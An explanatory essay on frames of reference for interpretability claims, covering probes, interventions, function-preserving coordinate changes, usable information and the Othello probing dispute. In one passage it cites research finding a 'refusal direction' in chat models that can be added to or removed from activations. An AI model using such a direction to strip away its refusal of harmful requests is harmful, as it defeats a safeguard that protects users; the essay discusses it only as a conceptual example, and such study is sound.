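# Do claims about what a neural network represents need a stated frame of reference?

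## What a claim about representation says, and what a frame of reference adds

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Interpretability is the field that studies what happens inside such programs. Its findings are often claims about representation, such as that part of a network "encodes" the language of a text, or that a language model "believes" a statement. Such a claim links an internal state of the network to something else, usually a property of the input or of the world. Whether the claim is a plain statement of fact, like saying that a drawer contains a letter, depends on what it leaves unstated.

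### Activations, probes and interventions

A network processes its input in steps called layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a chain. The first layer applies a function f₁ to the input a₀ to produce a₁ = f₁(a₀), the next produces a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on until the last layer produces the output. Each intermediate result is a list of numbers called the activation at that layer. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same.

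Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial list and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" by adding its own result back in. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and none of them is labeled. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic publish, compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a program whose variable names are missing. The engineer has to decide how to divide the memory into variables before asking what any of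 them represents.

Researchers attach meaning to these numbers in two main ways. One is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from activations. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) fed film reviews to three of Meta's Llama models and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They then trained twelve kinds of classifier to predict from it whether a review was positive or negative. On one standard set of reviews, the best probe of the largest model (8 billion weights) was right 96% of the time.

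The other is the intervention, a deliberate change to an activation to see how later computation or output changes. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) paired phrases of opposite sentiment and ran older, smaller models on both. They then copied the activation from one run into the other, but only along a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of the activation's entries. With a direction trained for the purpose, the swap reversed the model's output of "Positive" or "Negative" in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. A direction taken from a simple probe reversed it in only 16.8%, so success at reading a property from a network does not guarantee equal success at changing what the network does with it.

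### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* illustrates this with a map, in which the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be the activity of one artificial neuron or a direction in the residual stream, and the content might be a dog's head or the sentiment of a review.

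Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers sometimes use the word "feature" for a component of the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace (a direction, or a flat region that several directions span) and leave it to experiment to determine whether the subspace means anything. In neuroscience, a feature is typically something in the environment that a brain may or may not represent. Someone who reports finding "the sentiment feature" may therefore have found a direction, or shown that the model tracks sentiment, or both.

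Distinguishing vehicle from content also separates research on what a model represents from research on how it represents it. It is harder to explain what makes a given vehicle carry one content rather than another, and philosophers have proposed rival theories of content to do so.

### What "layer 20 encodes the sentiment of the review" leaves open

Take that sentence as a researcher might write it about a language model with thirty or so layers.

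The location in a claim like "layer 20 encodes sentiment" is less precise than it looks. In the largest model that Di Palma and colleagues tested, the best layer for one set of reviews was layer 3 when the probe received a summary of all the tokens, but layer 14 when it received only the last token. Even with the full summary, layer 14 trailed layer 3 by the equivalent of one review out of 1,821. Layers 4 and 16 came out on top on a second set of reviews, and layers 9 and 14 tied on a third. The claim may well be true if it means that a probe can read sentiment at layer 20, but it would then be equally true of a dozen other layers. Probe scores of this kind give little support to the stronger claim that sentiment resides in layer 20 and not elsewhere.

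A claim about what a model represents may also depend on which token is examined. Tigges and colleagues found that their models collected information about sentiment at tokens with no emotional charge of their own, such as commas and names. Removing the sentiment direction at every token eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews, and removing it only at the commas reduced that accuracy by 36%.

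The verb "represents" can also mean different things. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things a scientist may have shown to support the claim that a neural response represents a property. The response may be sensitive to the property, meaning that it carries information about it. It may be specific, varying mostly when the property varies. It may be invariant to other properties, as when a response to faces stays the same under different lighting. And it may be functional, meaning that later processing can use the information. In networks, as in brains, a response can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. A whole layer could hardly be specific to sentiment, since its activations also change with the film, the grammar and the length of the review, but a single direction within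 it might be.

Tests may also fail to show which property a response represents. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, an experimenter looks for a brain response that represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones are not. A response to colour would pass every test for ripeness with these apples. Only apples that stay green when ripe would expose the error, and an experimenter who never thought of colour would not look for them. Similarly, a response said to represent "sentiment" might instead represent genre, or the presence of words like "boring".

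Even the phrase "the review" leaves out the other reviews that the claim depends on. A probe's accuracy is measured over many reviews, so a single activation has no accuracy. An activation carries information about sentiment only relative to the activations the model would have produced for other texts, and that information may change if the other texts are different.

### The comparison with speed

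A car on a motorway overtakes a lorry doing 80 km/h. The car's speed is 100 km/h relative to the road, 20 km/h relative to the lorry, and zero relative to the car's own passengers. Physicists call the system they measure against a frame of reference, and "the speed of the car" has no value unless a frame is stated or understood.

Once somebody names the frame, the speed is a fact. A radar gun at the roadside can measure it, and a driver who guesses 90 is wrong. Anyone who knows the lorry's speed over the road can convert one figure into the other. So a quantity can be relative without being subjective. The choice of frame isn't arbitrary either. Speeding law concerns movement over the road, so a driver charged with speeding can't defend himself by saying he was only doing 20 relative to the lorry.

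Some quantities, which physicists call invariant, are the same in every frame. An observer on the verge and an observer in a third vehicle will agree that the car gains on the lorry at 20 km/h (at least at everyday speeds), and they will agree on whether the two collide. In special relativity, the speed of light in a vacuum is the same in every frame that is not accelerating.

For a neural network, a frame of reference is the set of choices we must make before a claim about what the network represents is true or false. The main candidates are the coordinates for the activations, the reader that extracts the property, the units into which we divide the network, the algorithm we attribute to it, and the theory of content or belief we apply.

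The comparison fits some of these better than others. Coordinates behave much as they do in physics. One can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, and a rule converts the old description into the new one. The comparison fits readers less well. If a simple probe fails to find sentiment in layer 20, no rule converts that result into the result for a more powerful probe or for layer 21. Interpretability researchers also still argue about which choices are acceptable, whereas physicists know which frames their laws permit.

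### Three complaints that sound alike

When a critic objects to a claim about representation, the objection may be any of three, and each calls for a different response.

The critic may mean that the sentence is incomplete. For example, "layer 20 encodes sentiment" is neither true nor false until someone says whether the reader is a simple probe or the rest of the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make this complaint about the popular idea that networks represent properties as directions. They cite research by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, the behaviour of a chat model that declines a harmful request. Arditi's team computed a single list of numbers. In one experiment they added it to the activations, where its length affects the result. In another they used it to remove everything in the activations along its line, where its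 length has no effect. Both experiments worked, and the team took both as evidence for one "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues accept both operations as valid, but argue that an arrow with a length and a line without one are different mathematical objects, and that "refusal direction" does not specify which of them the claim is about. The remedy is to add the missing information to the claim.

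Or the critic may grant that the sentence is complete but hold that the evidence does not settle it. For example, suppose a probe reads "sentiment" from layer 20 without error, but every positive review in the test was of a comedy. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, a method that relies on that data cannot recover either one separately. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which an observer can't tell apart by looking at them or weighing them but can with a magnet. There was a fact about the filings all along, and the observer lacked the right test. Here too the remedy is a better experiment, and stating the frame more carefully would not help.

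Finally, the critic may mean that there is no fact to settle, as when someone asks, with no purpose in view, whether a network's true parts are its neurons or its directions. Williams and colleagues reject the hope of finding the one correct way to take a network apart. They compare this to the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and nobody supposes that only one of these levels contains the real mechanisms. If they are right, neither adding words to the claim nor running another experiment will reveal which parts are the true ones, and it makes sense to ask a different question.

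People confuse these complaints because they all appear as the same disagreement, in which one side says the layer encodes sentiment and the other says it does not. A rough test is to imagine that both sides could measure anything they wanted. If more measurement would settle the disagreement, they lacked evidence. If they discover that they meant different things by "encodes", the sentence was incomplete. If they agree on what every word means, have every measurement they could ask for and still disagree, it becomes plausible that there was nothing to find. The test does not sort every case. "Which division of the network is best for detecting deception?" may well have an answer, so one could also say that the dispute over true parts came from a sentence that was incomplete because it did not state a purpose.

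### Three positions

On the larger question, whether claims about representation need a frame at all, researchers lean in three directions.

Some people think certain claims hold without any frame. The online post *coordinate free interpretability theory* looks for things in a network that could be assigned meaning without relying on coordinates. It treats neurons and directions as two ways of viewing the interior, says that probably neither is the right one, and assumes a better one exists. A simple candidate for a frame-free claim is that if two reviews produce exactly the same activations at every token of layer 20, no probe of that layer can tell them apart, and neither can any later layer, whatever coordinates one uses.

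Yao and colleagues hold that every representation claim needs a frame, and that a claim is incomplete without a statement of which changes to the activations count as mere changes of description. A defender of this view can reply that the example of the two reviews also has a frame, a very permissive one that allows every change of coordinates that keeps different activations different. To that extent the disagreement is about words, but there is a substantive question about whether the claims people care about, such as "this layer encodes sentiment", are as robust as the example.

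On the remaining view, claims about representation are tools, to be judged by how useful they are. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors a "real" structure. A recent movement called pragmatic interpretability goes further and measures progress by success on concrete tasks. Joshi and colleagues take this movement seriously, but they want to know when a tool that worked on one set of prompts should work on the next, and they think answering that requires stating exactly what the tool measures. A researcher can hold more than one of these positions. Williams and colleagues, for example, treat the division of a network into parts as a matter of purpose, but think a researcher can be wrong about the content of a given vehicle.

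## Changing a network's internal coordinates without changing what it computes

Coordinates are the easiest part of a frame of reference to study, because anyone can change them with algebra and check that the network still gives the same answers. If a measurement changes as a result, it depends on something besides what the network computes.

### The algebra

Call the activation at some layer h, and suppose the next step multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, so that the output is Wh. Take any invertible matrix D, meaning one whose effect a second matrix, D⁻¹, undoes. Now replace h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹. The output becomes

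(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = W(D⁻¹D)h = Wh,

which is what it was before, for every input. This is a function-preserving change: the weights and activations are different, but no output is.

A small example shows the activations and weights changing while the outputs stay the same. Suppose two inputs produce the activations u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and the weights are W = (2, 3), so the outputs are 2 and 3. Let D be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds a vector's second entry to its first and leaves the second unchanged. The new activations are Du = (1, 0) and Dv = (1, 1). The inverse of D has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so the new weights are WD⁻¹ = (2, 1). The outputs are still 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and 2×1 + 1×1 = 3.

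The angle between the two activations, however, has shrunk from 90 degrees to 45. Researchers usually report such angles as a cosine, which is uᵀv (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for activations at right angles, and here it rises from 0 to 0.71. Someone who used it to measure similarity in meaning would call the two inputs unrelated in the first network and fairly similar in the second, although both networks give the same output for every input.

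When u and v are multiplied by D, their dot product uᵀv becomes uᵀ(DᵀD)v. All lengths and angles stay the same if DᵀD is the identity matrix, which means D is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. Scaling everything by the same factor also preserves angles. Every other D changes some angles, so how far we can trust a cosine depends on which D leave the network's computation unchanged. A linear probe is less fragile, because replacing its weights p with pD⁻¹ gives exactly the same readings on the new activations.

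### Two experiments

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on two small image-classification networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. Cain multiplied the activations just before each network's final classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusted the classifier's weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in the digits network and 0.05 in the photograph network.

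Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The Jaccard overlap of the two lists (the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either) averaged 0.72 in both networks. This means the change replaced about 1.6 of the ten neighbours, since if 8.4 stay, the two lists contain 11.6 different images, and 8.4/11.6 is 0.72. Cain writes that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed, which is too high because the overlap counts every replacement twice, once for the image that leaves and once for the image that arrives.

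These averages depend on Cain's choice of matrix as well as on the networks. With a pure rotation, the cosines did not change. With a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the cosines in the photograph network changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of the images got a new nearest neighbour. A more extreme matrix would presumably have caused larger changes.

One of Cain's remedies is to agree on standard coordinates, for instance by whitening, which rescales the activations until they vary equally in every direction. Cosines taken after whitening don't depend on D, because whitening removes any stretch that D added, but they do depend on the inputs used to measure the variation. Whitening is also drastic, because it gives every direction equal weight, even one that contains mostly noise. In the digits network, the strongest direction had over 2,000 times the variance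 of the weakest before whitening.

A cosine that changes with the coordinates matters mainly when someone bases a decision on it. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) traced a measurement through to the decision based on it. The measurement is computed from a language model's activations and used to judge whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. One step is parallel analysis, a statistical method that counts the directions along which the activations vary more than expected by chance. To estimate chance variation, the method shuffles the values of each activation coordinate across the passage's tokens, independently of the other coordinates, and measures the variation again.

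The shuffling makes the count depend on the coordinates. Suppose the activations vary only in the first entry of the list. Shuffling that entry only reorders its values, so the shuffled data vary as much as the real data and the count is zero. If we then rotate the coordinates so that this variation is spread across three entries, those entries vary together. Shuffling them separately breaks the link between them, so the real data vary more along their main direction than the shuffled data do, and the count is one, provided the passage is long enough.

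Karasan rotated the residual stream of each of five small open language models in five ways, checked that the models still produced the same text, and ran the measurement on three sets of questions. That gave 75 comparisons between an original model and a rotated one. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of the passages and the final verdict changed for 26%. In a control on four of the models, Karasan simplified the method so that rotation could affect only the shuffled data, and 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed. Rerunning the original models with new random shuffles changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the verdicts, so random variation in the shuffling does not explain the result.

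The typical count was 39 and the typical shift was 2, so the verdicts were more sensitive to rotation than the counts were. Part of the 26% may also come from the design, because Karasan set the threshold for a verdict on the original models and kept it for the rotated ones. Someone who had only a rotated model would have set a threshold to suit it. We can avoid thresholds by checking whether a question's passage with the evidence scores higher than its passage without it. Rotation reversed that order for 10% of questions in the median comparison, which is smaller but still a fault in a measurement that is supposed to describe the model. Two alternative scores, built only from quantities that rotation preserves, changed by no more than rounding error. They separated the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score did, so in this case the dependence on coordinates was unnecessary.

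### What each part of a real network permits

The algebra applies only if the earlier part of the network can produce Dh. Whether it can depends on the operations on either side of h, which vary across the network.

| Place in the network | Changes that leave every output the same | Cosines between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Output of ReLU units | Reordering the units; multiplying each by its own positive number | Can change |
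| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation | Stay the same |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place | Stay the same |
| Queries and keys, without rotary position encoding | Any invertible matrix on the keys, with a compensating one on the queries | Can change |
| Queries and keys, with rotary position encoding | A separate rotation and scaling for each pair of entries | Can change |

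Many networks apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to each entry of an activation between one matrix of weights and the next. Tripling a ReLU's input triples its output, so we can triple the weights going into a unit and divide the weights coming out by three without changing the network's output. Mixing entries, however, can change the result. Applying the ReLU to the list (1, −1) and then applying D from the example above gives (1, 0), while applying D first gives (0, −1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that the only invertible matrices that give the same result before or after a ReLU are those that reorder the entries and multiply them by positive numbers. For GELU and sigmoid, two other common functions applied between layers,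 *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that the permitted matrices likewise only reorder and rescale.

This limits what Cain's experiment shows. If the layer before the classifier ends in a ReLU, as such layers often do, no choice of weights in that layer will produce Dh for a D that mixes entries. Producing Dh as an actual activation then requires an extra linear layer between the ReLU and the classifier, so a critic can fairly say that Cain compared two networks with slightly different architectures. The same problem arises in *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to compress language models. After the nonlinearity in a transformer's feed-forward layers, the weights cannot fully absorb the rotation.

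Despite this criticism, the cosine still depends on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling alone can change it without an extra layer. The lists (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Tripling the first entry of each gives (3, 1) and (3, 0), which have a cosine of 0.95. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. Besides rescaling a unit, one can duplicate it and split its outgoing weights between the copies, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. All three changes preserve the outputs but alter the table of similarities between inputs that neuroscientists use to compare networks with brains.

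Theiss and colleagues proved that, for inputs with many entries, such as images, a ReLU network computing any given function can, with enough extra units, have a similarity table that correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen reference table. For a table of 100 images, 4,949 extra units are always enough. The proof doesn't establish that trained networks have such tables, but it means that a match between a network's similarity table and a brain's can't by itself show that the two compute the same thing.

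The residual stream allows fewer changes of coordinates. Before a layer reads from the stream, many language models apply RMSNorm, which divides the stream's list of numbers by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change this size, so we can rotate everything that the layers write into the stream and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. (RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned number, but we can move those numbers into the next matrix first.) Stretching some directions more than others would change the size by a factor that depends on the input, so no fixed weights could compensate.

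LayerNorm, which some other models use, also subtracts the average of the entries, so it turns (5, 5, 5, 5) into zeros. A rotation could carry this list to (10, 0, 0, 0), whose average is 2.5, and LayerNorm would not turn that into zeros. For the one model with LayerNorm, Karasan therefore used only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place. Of these changes, both kinds of normalisation allow only rotations, which leave cosines in the residual stream unchanged. But rotations can change single entries, so "Entry 138 is large for negative reviews" may be true of a model and false of its rotated copy. Karasan's count failed because it treated the entries one at a time.

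Queries and keys behave quite differently. Transformers use them in attention, which moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query for one token and a key for another, and the product qᵀk determines how much the first token takes from the second. The query therefore has the same role as W in the example. With the query (2, 3) and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 2 and 3. The same D turns the keys into (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the query into (2, 1). The scores remain 2 and 3, but the cosine between the keys goes from 0 to 0.71. The model needs no extra layer for this, because the outputs of the query and key matrices are multiplied together directly. Yao and colleagues point out that the same change of weights leaves the residual stream unchanged, so a cosine can be arbitrary at one place in a model but not at another.

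Many current models narrow this freedom with rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of entries in a query or key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A matrix that mixed the pairs would interfere with this rotation. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that each pair can only be rotated and scaled, so a head with 128 entries has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. Heads that share one set of keys also share these numbers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that its own reduced list of permitted changes is complete for rotary encoding.

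The reduced freedom still allows cosines to change, as Yao and colleagues show, because each pair of entries can have its own scale. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles. Doubling the first pair of entries in every key and halving it in every query leaves the scores unchanged but raises the cosine between these two keys from 0 to 0.6. Some models also normalise their queries and keys, which can restrict the permitted changes further.

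Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method by Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with one another. This rule can discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys. They suggest instead measuring how much the attention score would change, on average over the queries, if one key replaced another. For the single query in the example, the scores are 2 and 3 in both sets of coordinates, so the difference between the keys is always 1.

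### Axes that the network or its training singles out

Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* gives a reason to think that some coordinates are better than others for interpreting a network. A processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to group information into bytes. Similarly, a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to line features up with individual neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. Olah calls a set of axes favored in this way a privileged basis.

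In ReLU layers, the permitted changes reorder and rescale the neurons but never mix them, and Godfrey and colleagues show that one can recover the neuron axes from these changes alone. A claim such as "one neuron in this layer responds to curves" therefore stays true under all of them, although the neuron's number and the size of its response may change. This does not establish that the axes are meaningful, and Olah acknowledged that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

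The neuron axes come from the choice of activation function, so a designer can remove them by choosing a different one. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, builds networks whose nonlinearity changes the length of a layer's activation vector but not its direction. Such a function commutes with every rotation, so one can rotate a hidden layer and adjust the weights on either side to compensate. Bird uses this freedom to simplify a layer until each unit on one side connects to only one unit on the other, without changing the network's outputs. The architecture of such a network gives no reason to prefer one set of perpendicular axes to another.

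The residual stream of an ordinary transformer also lacks a function that acts on each entry separately. Training may still favour some axes there because of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Plain gradient descent takes the same course however the coordinates are rotated. The course taken by Adam, a widely used optimiser, can depend on the rotation, because Adam sets each weight's step size from the squares of its past gradients, and squaring entries before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after it.

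In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) took two transformers that computed exactly the same function and differed only in that one had its queries and keys rotated, head by head. Both then learned to add numbers modulo 47 from the same data in the same order. For comparison, a second pair differed only by tiny random changes to the weights. Under Adam, the rotated pair disagreed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as the comparison pair. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the rotated pair's attention scores were 56% apart. Under gradient descent, and under a version of Adam with one step size for all weights, the rotated pair drifted no further apart than the comparison pair.

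At least in the heads of these small models, the coordinates in which Adam starts training therefore affect what the network computes, not just how one describes it. Singh did not test whether features line up with the axes. How much the axes matter also depends on the architecture. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating the coordinates barely affected how well Adam trained ResNet-50, an image classifier. In a transformer, rotation did hurt training, most noticeably in the weights that produce the values, the information that attention moves between tokens.

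These results give researchers good reason to look along the axes first. But however a network was trained, one can still rotate its residual stream afterwards without changing its outputs. A favoured axis is a result of how the network was trained, and a claim that relies on one should mention it.

### The one network that training produced

An objection that is harder to answer is that nobody studies a family of equivalent networks. Training produces one set of weights, and the angles between the network's activations are as much a fact as the weights are. If the cosine between two keys in a released model is 0.4, it doesn't matter that an equivalent network that nobody has built would give 0.7.

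Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that a cosine that a function-preserving change can alter is a property of the particular weights and the procedure that produced them, not of the function those weights compute. Anyone making a more general claim, such as that models of this kind store opposite sentiments in opposite directions, has to show that the geometry is the same across random starting points and training runs. Yao and colleagues add that researchers rarely do this.

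The narrower claim, that the cosine is 0.4 in the coordinates of the released weights, is true or false as stated. It may be all that someone monitoring a single model with fixed weights needs.

The copy of a model in use may not have the same internal coordinates as the original. Karasan notes that two compression methods, QuaRot and SpinQuant, rotate the residual stream before they store the weights at lower precision. The rotation itself preserves cosines between vectors in the stream, but a probe trained on the original model will give wrong results on the rotated copy unless the probe is rotated to match.

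Training might also favour one geometry among the many that a function allows, in which case we could learn more from a single network's geometry than the algebra suggests. Theiss and colleagues found a case where this would happen. They studied networks with two ReLU units that compute "exactly one of the two inputs is on", and larger networks that compute the same functions. Two of the larger networks could have almost unrelated similarity tables despite identical outputs. But among networks with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, each function has only one table, however many units the network has. In that table, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

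Many training procedures penalise large weights, which pushes networks in this direction. But the theorem covers only one-hidden-layer networks that have reached the minimum, and it holds only under certain conditions, which we can't assume a large language model satisfies. Singh's twins are a reason for caution. They started with the same function and trained on the same data, but under Adam, rotating the starting coordinates was enough to lead them to different solutions.

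## Encoding a property, and the reader it is encoded for

An invertible change of coordinates can change a cosine but not the accuracy of the best linear probe, so "a probe can read sentiment from layer 20" is a more stable basis for a claim about encoding than an angle is. But such a claim depends on the probe, and researchers disagree about which probes to allow. One way to avoid this disagreement is to define "encodes" without probes, as "carries information about" in the information-theoretic sense.

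### Information without a reader

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of a set of reviews are positive, the sentiment of a randomly chosen review has an entropy of one bit, the same as a fair coin toss. The mutual information between a property T and an activation R is the part of this uncertainty that disappears for someone who knows the activation:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

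where H(T) is the entropy of the property and H(T | R) is the average entropy that remains given the activation.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this is the natural quantity for a probe to estimate, and then derive an awkward result from it. Their example is BERT, an early transformer that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Processing data can't add information about T, because anyone who has the original data can do the processing too, so BERT's activations carry no more information about T than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. The sentence then carries no more information about T than the activations do, so the two amounts are equal.

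This argument holds for any T, including sentiment and whether the review contains an odd number of e's. It also holds without training. Pimentel and colleagues point out that even if each sentence were assigned a list of random numbers, the lists would carry all the information in the sentences, because two lists would practically never be the same. On this reading, "layer 20 encodes sentiment" is true, but it is a fact about the reviews and would be just as true of layer 3 or of a network with random weights.

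The assumption that different inputs never produce the same activation is mild, although it ignores the fact that real computers round numbers. It fails where a network discards part of its input, as an image classifier does by the time it outputs a single label. It also fails for the activation at a single token in a model that processes text from left to right, since the activation at the third word can't depend on the fourth. In these cases mutual information is informative about the network, since a value of zero means that no reader of any kind can recover the property.

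A real probe can only underestimate mutual information, apart from sampling error, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, even if it is complex. Their own experiment shows a difficulty with this advice. They trained probes with several layers to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's activations and once from fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers and ignores the rest of the sentence. They argue that BERT's activations identify the word and so must carry at least as much information as fastText's lists. Yet in six of the eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower, because some of the information was harder to extract from BERT with the limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future research should define and measure ease of extraction instead.

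### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed a measure of this kind. They start with a set V of permitted readers. Each reader f receives either an activation x or nothing (written ∅), and assigns a probability to every possible value of the property. If the true value turns out to be y, the reader pays a penalty of −log₂ f[x](y). A reader that gave the true value a probability of 1 pays nothing, one that gave it 1/2 pays one bit, and one that gave it 1/4 pays two. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any reader in V can achieve:

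H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

The usable information is the amount by which access to the activation lowers this penalty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information, but a smaller V can give a very different result. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with any topic as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a program that processes ordinary language can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no computation can create mutual information. This fits the common observation that a property becomes easier to read in later layers of a network, even though those layers can't contain more information about it than the input does.

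*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative". The frame here is V, the set of readers. Adding readers to V can't raise the lowest penalty, so a larger set that includes a linear reader can predict at least as well as that reader alone. If the linear reader fails, the larger set may still succeed.

The amount of training data may also belong in the frame. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure of information for a reader that has only a limited number of training examples. By that measure too, processing can increase information.

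### Two bits

Suppose an activation consists of two independent fair bits, a and b, and the property is whether they differ. The four possible activations, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), are equally likely, and the bits differ in the second and third.

A linear reader computes w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "they differ" if the result is positive. To be right every time, it would need

c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 for the two cases where the bits are the same, and

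w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0 for the two cases where they differ.

Adding the first pair of conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, which is a contradiction. A linear reader can get at most three of the four cases right, an accuracy of 75%, for example by answering "they differ" whenever a + b is more than 0.5. A reader that can multiply can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they don't, so its accuracy is 100%.

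The mutual information is one bit, since the activation determines whether the bits differ. The reader that multiplies can use all of it. How much a linear reader can use depends on how it reports its confidence. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, passes its weighted sum through a smooth curve to get a probability, and here it can use zero bits. Its sums for the two "differ" cases always have the same total as its sums for the two "same" cases, so any gain in one case is offset by losses at least as large in the others, and its best option is to answer 50% every time. A linear reader that only notes which side of a line the activation falls on, and reports how often the bits differ on that side, can use 0.31 bits. Even "a linear probe can't read it" is therefore incomplete as a statement about usable information, and 75% accuracy is compatible with either figure.

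Now suppose the activation contains a and a third bit, d, that is 1 when a and b differ. Since a and d determine b, the total information is the same as before, but a linear reader can now read the property from d. Multiplying an activation by an invertible matrix doesn't change how well the best linear reader does, so no such matrix turns the first activation into the second. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

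### Black or white, mine or yours

A dispute about a network that plays Othello depended on this structure. Othello is a game on an 8×8 board in which Black and White take turns placing discs. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "A4", with no information about the rules or the board, and had to predict the next move. Even so, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

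Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20% with linear probes, but it fell to 1.7% with probes that had one hidden layer. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" otherwise. The current player is Black on odd-numbered moves and White on even-numbered ones. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

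| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer: black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

These scores include empty squares, which are easy to recognise, so the 75.0% here arises differently from the 75% in the two-bit example. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%, so both linear results for black and white are close to what we would expect from a probe that can detect emptiness but very little about colour.

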